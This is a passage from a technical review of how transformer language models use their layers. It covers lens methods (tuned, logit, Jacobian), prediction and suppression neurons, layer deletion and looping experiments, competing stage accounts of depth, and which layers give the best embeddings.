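- **Average probability.** The tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability in early layers as the model does in its final output. This rules out a general bias towards common words. However, a lens with no information would pass the same test. In the example, "the" averages 40% under both the lens and the final output.
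- **Differences between layers.** The training method is the same at every layer, but common tokens dominate only the early readings. This shows that the vectors of early and late layers contain different information. It would also happen if early vectors simply contained less of it.
- **Retraining.** Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens for Pythia 6.9B in which "the" contributed a thousandth as much to the loss as before. It was still the second most common top reading in the early layers.

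The retraining result is the best evidence that the early vectors themselves favour "the", but it isn't conclusive. The lens applies one matrix and one constant to the whole vocabulary, so training on other common words could also raise the score of "the" if their unembedding vectors are similar to its own.

The logit lens gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early readings. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers. But the evidence for early guesses of common words then comes from a lens trained to match the model's output. A stronger test would be to weaken the direction for "the" in an early layer and check whether the model's later predictions change. Gupta and colleagues don't report one.

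A newer method avoids training on the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in a layer's vector would affect the final vectors at the same position and all later ones:

J = average of ∂(final vector at t') / ∂(layer's vector at t), over prompts and positions with t' ≥ t

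Jacobian lens(h) = Norm(J·h) · W

The average covers a thousand prompts. Because the lens has no constant term and isn't fitted to the model's predictions, it has no built-in tendency to return common words when information is scarce.

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens gives noisy readings that are mostly impossible to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Many readings in this range match neither the input nor the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, the middle-layer readings included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" while the model wrote out the numbers. The readings switched to the next token only in the last few layers.

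This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model holds an explicit next-token guess from the start and gradually improves it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a related criticism by Gurnee and colleagues, who argue that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on problems with unspoken intermediate steps. A layer may contain enough information to predict the answer before the model has worked it out in a form that later layers use.

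The Jacobian lens is itself biased towards broader concepts because it averages over later positions as well as the current one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) separates the lens's readings into tokens the model is about to produce and concepts that matter further ahead. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main results held when they counted only effects on the current position. Still, noisy readings in the early layers may only mean that an average over many contexts describes those layers poorly.

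The safest version of Guess-then-Refine is therefore that vectors from the early layers support little more than a guess based on word frequency, though it is still unclear whether the model itself makes that guess.

### Which tokens settle early

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual choice became the top reading of the tuned lens. The averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, are:

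| Predicted token | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 16% |
| Third token of a three-token fact | 12 | 38% |
| Single-token fact | 15 | 47% |
| Noun, verb or adjective | About 20 | 63% |
| Second token of a three-token fact | 20 | 63% |
| First token of a three-token fact | 27 | 84% |

Prepositions and punctuation also appear early. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. But if the lens returns "the" whenever information is scarce, "the" will appear early every time it is the final choice. Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the layer after which the token stayed on top. This measure has the problem too, because a default answer that turns out to be right can also stay on top from the start.

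The results for facts are less open to this objection, since names are rarely among the most common tokens. The prompts asked for facts such as where the Statue of Liberty is, and the analysis used only correct answers. The token "City" is easy to predict after "New York", but to predict "New" the model must already have identified the place. This would explain why the first token of an answer takes the most layers to appear and the later tokens take fewer.

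In Llama 3 8B, the first token of a multi-token fact appeared around layer 25, while a single-token fact appeared around layer 20. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token may take more layers because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow. The facts themselves might instead explain the difference, since the model may have learned less about places and people with longer names. When the model gave a wrong answer, the first token of a multi-token answer took no more layers than a single-token answer, so answer length alone can't be the cause.

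### Swapping a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a lens. Gupta and colleagues gave the models prompts that began with four solved examples. Some prompts used questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with the answer options A, B, C and D. Others used film-review sentences from SST, a sentiment test with the answer options "positive" and "negative".

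In tuned lens readings, the valid answers usually rise to the top of the ranking within the first half of the model, and their order changes after that. In Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked MMLU option switches repeatedly, while the sentiment predictions lean towards "positive" on average until the last layer.

The researchers then tested this two-step process with activation patching:

1. They ran an SST prompt and saved the vector at the last position, where the model produces its answer, at a chosen layer.
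2. They ran an MMLU prompt and replaced the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers run and recorded whether the model answered with a letter or with a sentiment.

With the vector inserted in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. With the vector inserted past a transition layer, it answered "positive" or "negative", although the rest of the prompt was a multiple-choice question. The type of answer therefore becomes fixed in the last token's vector at a certain depth, and later layers don't correct it.

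After an early swap, the last token's vector comes entirely from the sentiment task, so the model can give a letter only if later attention layers bring in information from the MMLU prompt. If the transition falls near the middle of the model, as the lens readings suggest, useful information still reaches the last token well after 20% of depth, which is further evidence that mixing doesn't stop completely in the middle layers.

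The experiment doesn't confirm Gupta and colleagues' proposal that the later layers reason between the options. Testing it would require swapping vectors between two MMLU questions with different correct answers. If the model gave the first question's letter even when the swap came just after the transition, it would also have chosen the option by that point.

The tuned lens predicted the transition well in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B, it placed the transition too late because its top readings included lower-case versions of the letters and "neutral", which wasn't a valid answer. The lens's exact ranking is evidently less reliable than the general pattern.

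### Neurons that promote or suppress words

The MLPs contain more direct evidence of when the model turns its features into words. Each hidden neuron of an MLP adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Multiplying w by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on the score of every vocabulary item, apart from the final normalisation:

effects = w · W

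Most neurons have small effects on the scores of many tokens. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Lad and colleagues identify both types from the distribution of a neuron's effects across the vocabulary. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised effects, is 3 for a normal distribution and high when a few values lie far from the rest. Skew, the average third power, is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

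For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 items, and a neuron raises 10 of them by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The neuron's effects have a kurtosis of 98 and a skew of 9.8, so it counts as a prediction neuron. If it lowers the 10 items by 1 instead, the kurtosis is the same but the skew is −9.8, so it counts as a suppression neuron.

This method needs only the weights, but it assumes that the activation is positive. This is nearly true in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use GELU, because its output never falls far below zero. Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two numbers, either of which can be negative. A negative activation would make a prediction neuron lower the scores of its words, so the labels are less certain for these models.

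Lad and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network and become more common until about 85% of the way through. Their number then falls over roughly the last 10% of layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them. The logit lens's distribution approaches the model's final distribution fastest in the layers where prediction neurons become more common.

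The 85% peak falls where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the start of refinement, but that point means something different in the two accounts. If prediction neurons build the prediction, much of that work happens in the second half of what Mix-Compress-Refine calls the compression phase. Only the rise of suppression neurons coincides with its refinement phase.

The proportion of these neurons varies widely between models. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. This is 5 to 8 times the density in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times that in Pythia. Phi-1, an earlier model in the family, has fewer prediction neurons, and its provisional prediction approaches the final one more slowly. These are correlations across a few model families that also differ in training data, so they don't show that more prediction neurons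 make a model better.

To test whether neurons work in groups, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The probes used the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL, individually or in combination. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. A neuron that suppresses "-ing" words is informative when it stays inactive. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model.

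A group of neurons can do better than a single neuron because different neurons make different mistakes. If three neurons were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The probe shows that the information is spread over several neurons, but not that the model combines them in the same way. The comparison with the model also favours the probe, which was trained on this one yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

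### The last layers can lower confidence too

Lad and colleagues originally called their last stage "residual sharpening". They proposed that suppression neurons remove unlikely words, which concentrates the probability on fewer candidates. In support, they found that running a block of five layers twice lowered the entropy of the final prediction when the block came from the second half of the network, so the model became more confident. The conference version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), renamed the stage "residual calibration" but kept the same figures in the abstract.

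The new name fits the evidence better, because the last layers can also spread probability over more candidates. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined the last MLP of the smallest GPT-2 neuron by neuron. Five neurons push the output towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma, and another ten mostly suppress wrong candidates. Removing the ten raised perplexity by 1.3%, while removing the five raised it by only 0.2%, although the five produce a much larger output.

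Balogh also measured how the whole MLP changes the probability of the correct next token. The study used seven other neurons to indicate how predictable the text was. When none of them was active, the MLP raised the correct token's probability by 0.187 on average. When all seven were active, it lowered it by 0.020. The average effect was negative whenever at least five were active, which was the case for 89% of the 204,800 tokens.

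Even so, in the most predictable group, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. It made the top choice more accurate while reducing the average probability of the correct token. This can lower the training loss overall, because confident errors add heavily to it. Lowering a correct token's probability from 90% to 88% increases the loss by 0.02 nats, while raising one from 1% to 20% reduces it by 3 nats.

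The model can also lower its confidence through the final normalisation. Suppose two candidates have scores of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98%. A neuron can add a vector in a direction that has no direct effect on either score through the unembedding matrix. But if this doubles the length of the token's vector, normalisation halves the vector's other components, and the scores become 2 and 0. The first candidate still ranks first, but its probability falls to 88%. Some neurons in the final layer, known as entropy neurons, work this way. They change the model's confidence with little effect on which token ranks first, so neither a lens's top token nor a count of suppression neurons would reveal them.

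## Removing, swapping and skipping layers: rival divisions of depth

Researchers test whether the rest of the model depends on a layer by deleting the layer, moving it or skipping it for some of the tokens. Lens readings and neuron counts don't show this. The results have led to several rival ways of dividing the layers into phases, some of which put the main boundary in the middle of the compression phase of Mix-Compress-Refine.

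### Deleting one layer or swapping two

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and, in a separate test, swapped adjacent layers. They didn't retrain the models. On a million tokens of text, most of the altered models made the same top prediction as the original 72% to 95% of the time, and models with more layers were more robust.

The exceptions came at the ends of the stack. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined the predictions, and the model spread its probability over a great many words. Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 is more robust partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so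 encourages redundancy. GPT-2 also has fewer parameters in each layer, and the researchers couldn't separate the two possible causes.

In the middle of the stack, a swap did less harm than a deletion. If f₁ and f₂ are the contributions of two adjacent layers, the three cases are:

normal order: h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

swapped: h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h))

first of the two deleted: h + f₂(h)

When neither layer's output depends much on what the other adds, the first two lines are both close to h + f₁(h) + f₂(h), while the third lacks f₁(h). The swap results therefore suggest that neighbouring middle layers work largely independently of each other, though a layer may still depend on one much further down.

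### Why a small effect is hard to interpret

A layer can do important work and still seem dispensable, because other layers may compensate when it is removed. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the correct token's score and layer 20 normally adds 1, but layer 20 adds 3 when the score reaching it is low. Deleting layer 10 then lowers the final score by only 1, a third of what layer 10 contributed. Lad and colleagues cite research on this kind of self-repair. They suggest that residual connections lead training to form many short, overlapping paths through the network, so no single path is essential.

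Deleting a layer can also exaggerate its importance. Some of the damage may occur because later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. In Llama 3 8B, for example, deleting the first layer would also remove the massive activation and the attention sinks that depend on it.

### Four stages

Lad and colleagues combined the deletion results with attention patterns, probes and neuron counts to propose four stages:

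1. **Detokenization.** The first layers join nearby tokens. The model is extremely sensitive to changes here.
2. **Feature engineering.** Up to about the midpoint, the model builds features from the context. Probes recover more and more information from the vectors, but the logit lens makes little progress towards the final prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** In the second half, many components, especially MLP neurons, turn these features into candidate next tokens. They work like voters, so losing one layer rarely changes the result.
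4. **Residual sharpening.** The last few layers, where suppression neurons are most common, make the final adjustments.

The ratio of attention's output size to the MLP's is highest in the early layers and falls with depth, which fits a shift from gathering context to using it. In GPT-2, however, the ratio rises again in the final layers. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

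They also warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that some kinds of token may follow a different course. The lens curves and prediction neurons support the midpoint fairly well. The line between the first two stages is less well supported, because the deletion results single out the first layer, while detokenization can continue for several more.

### Two halves

Csordás and colleagues found a simpler division in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. On ten maths problems from GSM8K, each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream held fairly steady in the first half of the model and dropped sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention. Contributions rose again only in the last few layers.

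Part of the decline in layers' relative contributions occurs simply because the residual stream grows. If every layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream, the stream's length after n layers is 10√n, ignoring the embedding. The next layer's relative contribution is then 1/√n, which is 0.5 after 4 layers, 0.25 after 16 and 0.18 after 32. This curve falls smoothly, so the sudden drop near the middle must have an additional cause.

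Through much of the first half of the model, a layer's contribution tends to point against the residual stream, which suggests that the layer erases existing features. Around the middle, the cosine similarity between contribution and stream turns positive, and layers begin to strengthen features already there. Contributions that point along the stream also lengthen it faster, which makes later contributions smaller relative to it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity is a crude guide, because a layer that erases one feature while writing a new one looks as if it only erases.

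Csordás and colleagues skipped layers to test what the second half of the model does. Skipping a second-half layer at every token affected the output about as much as skipping a first-half layer, but affected later layers much less. They then skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens, which the change could reach only through attention. Skipping second-half layers had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half refines the current token's prediction and doesn't compute intermediate results for reuse.

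Compensation also complicates this conclusion, because if several late layers wrote the same useful information, skipping any one of them would have no effect. Disabling the whole second half of the layers for earlier tokens would remove those substitutes. A similar intervention, switching off Llama 3's attention after layer 16, barely affected three-digit addition.

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models do anything new. They trained linear maps from each layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But the best match can still be poor, and what the maps fail to predict could include computation that only the larger model performs.

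*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated much of this work on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It again found a change from building features to refining them, at a similar relative depth in small and large models. The exact depth varied with the measure. The cosine similarity turned positive at 56% to 75% of depth in all but one case. The logit lens's divergence from the final prediction fell to half its maximum at 75% to 95% of depth, except in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it did so at 7% on GSM8K but 89% on a harder maths test. Hu and colleagues admit that the lens measures are somewhat unstable.

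### Do harder questions use more layers?

A layer can build only on results from the layers below it. If a model answers a question in several steps without writing them down, it should therefore compute the later steps in later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score:

depth score = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the importance of layer l, which they measured by skipping that layer. In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2; with the order reversed, it is 3. They used 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps, or hops, in the question set MQuAKE. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

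But the score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss the combination if the model combined the steps in the last token's vector, just in time to predict the next token. Another of their tests partly covers this gap. They replaced one token's vector at a given layer with an average vector and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and tokens from later steps didn't matter any deeper into the model than the others. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

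Hu and colleagues compared everyday sentence completion, school maths and competition maths, and also found no steady increase with difficulty. In all four ordinary instruction-tuned models, the cosine boundary fell 4 to 14 percentage points later for school maths than for sentence completion. But it fell slightly earlier for competition maths than for school maths, so difficulty can't explain the pattern. Extra training to produce long chains of reasoning made no consistent difference. Models with this training seem to reason better by writing more tokens, each of which gives them another pass through the layers.

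A more controlled test by Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, produced a different result. They wrote short family stories in which the model must combine two to ten relationships. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Every answer is a single token, so easy tokens later in an answer can't dilute the measurement.

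Family words became readable with the logit lens about two-thirds of the way up in every model. In the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Small models showed little difference, but they also answered badly at every length. Curth and colleagues then changed one relationship in a story and patched in vectors from the original version to follow that information through the layers. With longer chains, the models generally began combining information across tokens earlier, and so used more layers to combine it.

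This may reconcile the two sets of results. If a hard question makes the model start sooner, the extra work falls in the first half, and a score designed to measure a shift towards later layers won't detect it. However, the patching used at most 30 stories per setting and included cases where the model answered incorrectly.

A model that can't solve a problem in one pass can't be used to measure how much depth the solution needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on two-hop questions, which required following a link from one person to another and then recalling a birth year. Without any background text, every design except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. If models of this size don't compute more deeply on two-hop questions, the reason may simply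 be that they lack the skill to answer them.

Training appears to matter more than architecture. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, whereas a fine-tuned Llama mostly didn't. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), Kapl, Angelis and colleagues trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. They grew some of these from shallower models by duplicating the middle layers. The best growing method produced the same architecture and prediction loss as ordinary training, but the grown model relied more on its late layers and scored 48% on simple reasoning tasks, compared with 35% for the ordinary one. Pre-norm design therefore doesn't inevitably leave the second half of a model weakly used.

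### Conceptualising, reasoning and textualising

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) present a newer hypothesis in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*. They propose that "conceptualising" layers at the start turn words into concepts, "reasoning" layers in the middle reason with those concepts, and "textualising" layers at the end turn the result back into words. If they are right, the same question in English and Chinese should produce similar vectors in the middle layers and different ones in the first and last layers.

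Llama 3 8B Instruct behaved this way on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles. The cosine similarity between the two versions of a question rose from 0.58 in the first layer to a peak of 0.85 in the thirteenth, then fell to 0.36 in the last. By contrast, the similarity between different questions in the same language fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end. The results were similar for Qwen2 7B, five languages and four sets of logic and maths problems.

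The exact boundaries are less convincing. Shao and colleagues end the conceptualising stage after the second layer because growth in cross-language similarity first slows there, although it keeps rising for about ten more layers. They use a different measure to start the textualising stage after layer 30. Cross-language similarity begins its steady fall after layer 24, so their evidence would also support an earlier boundary, closer to the one in Mix-Compress-Refine.

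They also divide the reasoning layers into active and idle ones. A layer counts as idle if the vectors before and after it have a cosine similarity above 0.94, which in Llama applies to roughly layers 21 to 30. "Idle" is a poor description of these layers because their changes can add up. A cosine of 0.95 is a turn of 18 degrees, and ten such turns, each in a new perpendicular direction, would leave a cosine of only 0.60 between the first vector and the last. The similarity between languages also falls sharply across these layers.

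To test the division, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned one group of layers at a time. These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Layers trained | ProofWriter | FOLIO (logic) | LogicalDeduction | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 55.4 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Conceptualising | 37.3 | 53.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| Active reasoning | 57.7 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 67.9 |
| Idle reasoning | 48.1 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 65.2 |
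| Textualising | 46.4 | 55.5 | 45.3 | 56.5 |

Training the active reasoning layers worked best on all three logic tests, but that group has 18 to 20 layers and the conceptualising and textualising groups have only two each, so it also had far more trainable weights. On GSM8K, training the first two layers worked better than training the twenty active reasoning layers, which the number of weights can't explain. Shao and colleagues suggest that Llama's main difficulty with these problems is translating the wording into concepts. In Qwen2 7B, training any of the groups lowered the GSM8K score.

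Fine-tuning can show which layers improve performance when changed, but the model may do its reasoning in other layers. Changing the first two layers alters the input to all the others, so the improvement on GSM8K could come from better reasoning in layers whose weights stayed the same.

Work on symbolic rules also suggests that the middle layers hold abstract content. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise patterns such as ABBA in one vocabulary ("cat dog dog cat") and tested it on another ("oil pig pig oil"). In Qwen3 8B, the probe transferred best in the middle layers, where word identity was also harder to recover.

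The same study scored attention heads by how much they combine information rather than preserve it. The combining heads were concentrated in Qwen3's middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the preserving heads reduced it least. This is causal evidence that combining heads matter for reasoning, although the score uses only the size of each head's output over time.

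### Repeating the middle layers

If the middle layers do useful work, running them again might help. Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) tested this idea on the 16-layer OLMo 2 1B in *Encode, Think, Decode*. They measured how far each layer turns the token vectors and placed boundaries where the rate of turning changed. This gave seven layers for encoding, four for "thinking" and five for decoding. They then repeated the final 1.25% of training with the four thinking layers looped, adding no parameters or data.

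| Passes through layers 8–11 | Factual knowledge | Reading comprehension | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6 | 52.2 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 38.1 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 37.6 | 56.1 | 54.4 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 37.7 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |

Factual recall barely changed, while reading comprehension and GSM8K scores improved substantially. Accuracy on the harder MATH problems fell after three passes, but the model solved so few of them that these differences are hard to interpret.

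Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. Running all 16 layers twice takes as many layer passes as running the four-layer thinking block five times, but it raised the average of the two maths scores only from 24.3 to 25.0, while repeating the thinking block raised it to 30.5. Looping the middle 12 layers twice did nearly as well in maths as looping the thinking block for the same total number of layer passes (29.3 against 29.6). For maths, therefore, looping those four particular layers matters less than keeping the first and last layers out of the loop. Reading comprehension improved most when the loop covered layers 4 to 7.

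Position also matters in a 28-layer speech model. According to *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026), looping layers 9 to 11 improved understanding by 6.3 points and reasoning by 3.6 points compared with looping layers 15 to 17. Looping layers 15 to 17 helped with the style of the reply, while looping layers 3 to 5 made the model worse at transcribing speech.

Repeating layers usually fails in a model that wasn't trained for it. Kapl and colleagues found that repeating middle layers rarely helped their ordinary model but sometimes doubled the accuracy of models grown by duplicating layers on a copying task. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that naive looping steadily degrades a frozen model, and attributes this to a shift in the scale of its vectors. A second pass adds the block's outputs again, so the layers above receive a stream unlike the one they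 were trained on. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) lists further cases in which adding loops to conventionally trained models brought no gain.

The blogger dnhkng describes at least one exception in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. Duplicating seven middle layers of Qwen2 72B, without any further training, produced the top-ranked model on a public leaderboard in 2024.

With suitable training, a looped middle block can carry out one step of a problem per pass. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to do this by supervising the intermediate steps. On problems with more than ten steps, it scored 53%, while a model of the same size trained to write out its reasoning scored 2.5%. This shows that middle layers can support step-by-step computation, but not that they already do so in an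 ordinary model.

### The accounts on one 32-layer model

The boundaries are easier to compare when they are all given as layers of a 32-layer model. Shao and colleagues' boundaries come directly from Llama 3 8B, and the others are converted from relative depth.

| Account | Changes after layer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mix-Compress-Refine | 6 and 27 | Attention patterns, token norms, entropy |
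| Four stages | The first few, 16 and 29 | Deletions, lens curves, neuron types |
| Two halves, Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | Relative contributions, skipped layers |
| Two halves, Qwen2.5 | 18 to 24 | Direction of contributions |
| Conceptualise, reason, textualise | 2 and 30 | Similarity between languages and between layers |
| Encode, Think, Decode | 14 and 22 | How far each layer turns the vectors |
| Gradual refinement | None | Smooth drift between layers, harmless swaps |

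The accounts agree mainly on the first and last layers. Every staged account with three or more parts gives these layers separate roles, and Csordás and colleagues also found unusual behaviour there. The accounts differ over how many layers belong to each end. The encoding stage covers two layers in one account and fourteen in another, partly because the second includes looking up facts as part of encoding.

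Mix-Compress-Refine and the two-halves account are largely compatible, since they rest on different measurements. The BOS token can dominate the residual stream from layer 7 to layer 27 while the contributions to content tokens change near layer 16. The two accounts may share a boundary, because the norms of content tokens start to grow around the middle, which would also shrink each layer's relative contribution. Prediction ensembling and the second half also largely describe the same layers, in which the model turns existing information into a prediction.

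The findings do conflict on layers 21 to 27. Shao and colleagues classify most of them as idle, but Lad and colleagues find many of the neurons that build the prediction there, and Csordás and colleagues find that skipping late layers changes the output as much as skipping early ones. The interventions are evidence that these layers are not idle. The findings also conflict on mixing, since layers up to about 16 still affect later tokens.

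### Gradual refinement without stages

Perhaps none of these boundaries marks a true stage. According to the iterative inference view, which Lad and colleagues discuss as background to their own, every layer changes the vector slightly, in a way that tends to reduce the prediction error. The smooth drift between layers that Belrose and colleagues found supports this view, as do the harmless swaps of middle layers and the match between shallow and deep models at equal relative depth.

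Some boundaries could also result from the way researchers define them. Suppose the lens's divergence from the final prediction falls linearly to zero over 32 layers, while its overlap with the final top five tokens rises linearly from 0 to 1. A boundary defined as half the maximum divergence would fall at layer 16, and one defined as an overlap of 0.3 would fall at about layer 10, although nothing special happens at either layer. Hu and colleagues used these two definitions. Their curves do change sharply in the second half, but the spread in their boundaries is what one would expect if the change takes place over many layers.

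Gradual refinement explains the looping results less well. If all layers made the same kind of small improvement, it shouldn't matter much which ones a model repeats, but repeating the middle layers helps and repeating the first or last layers can hurt. Gradual refinement also doesn't predict the abrupt appearance of massive activations or the sharp fall in a layer's effect on later tokens.

Kapl and colleagues trained two models that come close to comparing the two views directly. Both had 12 distinct layers and ran 24 in total by reusing layers. One ran the whole stack twice, while the other kept four separate layers at each end and repeated only the middle four. The model with separate ends had a slightly lower prediction loss (2.05 against 2.07) and scored higher on maths word problems (6.9% against 3.3%), but the fully repeated model did slightly better on simple reasoning tasks (41.2%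 against 39.9%).

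## Which layer is best for which task

Many applications use a layer's vectors directly, so the rival accounts of depth matter in practice. A document search needs one vector per document, and an error detector needs vectors that separate right answers from wrong ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues expect such embedding tasks to work best with vectors from the compressed middle layers, and text generation to need all the layers. The evidence on generation is clear, but the evidence on embedding tasks conflicts, and some of the conflict may come from the way researchers combine many token vectors into one.

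### The case for middle-layer embeddings

Skean and colleagues scored every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which tests how well texts can be compared, grouped and classified when each is represented by a single vector. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer scored higher than the last one, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

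The number of tasks on which another layer beats the last one is weaker evidence against the last layer than it seems. If all 24 layers of Pythia 410M were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, another layer would still beat the last one 96% of the time. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that this happened on 96.6% of tasks for this model.

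The size of the gap between the last layer and the best is more informative. In that paper, Pythia 410M averaged 49.8% with its last layer and 53.3% with its best, and Mamba 130M averaged 46.9% and 50.9%. The gap was narrowest, 64.7% against 66.8%, in LLM2Vec 8B, a version of Llama 3 with further training for embedding tasks. Part of the gap can come from choosing the best layer after seeing the scores. If 24 equally good layers had scores that varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would beat the last by about 1.9 points on average. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers tend to score alike.

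Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger decoder-only models. The average score peaked between 25% and 75% of the models' depth, where it was 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers. They also trained linear probes on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on film-review sentiment, and probe accuracy again peaked in the middle layers.

The researchers describe this as a precise match with the compression phase. But that phase covers 65% of the network, so a layer picked at random would fall inside it about two times in three. They also trained the probes for only one pass through the data, with the same learning rate at every layer. Unless they rescaled the vectors, which they don't mention, probes on layers with longer vectors would have learned at a different speed, and this could change the shape of the curve.

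Neither group shows that compression makes the middle layers useful. The 2024 paper found a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in the middle layers and scores on the MMLU knowledge test in Llama 3 8B, and no such relationship in Mamba2 8B. The paper suggests that Llama does better because it compresses more. However, Mamba2 scored 26.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little success that could correlate with entropy. Low entropy also mostly reflects the length of the BOS vector, so we can learn little from it about the content vectors that an embedding needs.

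### A dip where the peak should be

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce embeddings. On MTEB classification, retrieval and similarity tasks, scores improved through the early layers, stalled or fell about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, and recovered near the top. The entropy of the token vectors was lowest in the same region. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last.

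They also tested whether a layer's vectors reflect meaning or just shared words. Each item consists of three texts, for example:

- Anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The researchers scale each text's vector to length 1, so the distance between two texts depends only on the angle θ between their vectors:

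distance = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Suppose the anchor has a cosine of 0.98 with the distractor and 0.92 with the paraphrase. The distances are then 0.2 and 0.4. The layer fails because it places "inside" and "outside" closer together than two descriptions of the same scene. A layer that ordered the three distances at random would pass a third of the time.

The tests used 125,000 comparisons on statements of fact and 4,752 sets of image captions. With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in later layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second. The embedding models passed nearly all the factual items, in which the distractor names a different person or thing. They did much worse on captions that changed only an attribute or a relation, as in the motorcycle example.

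A linear probe had the most trouble recovering the input token in the middle layers, the same layers where shared words most misled the comparison. Rizwan and colleagues describe these layers as a transitional region, in which the model has suppressed the wording but hasn't yet organised the meaning.

### Pooling and the BOS token

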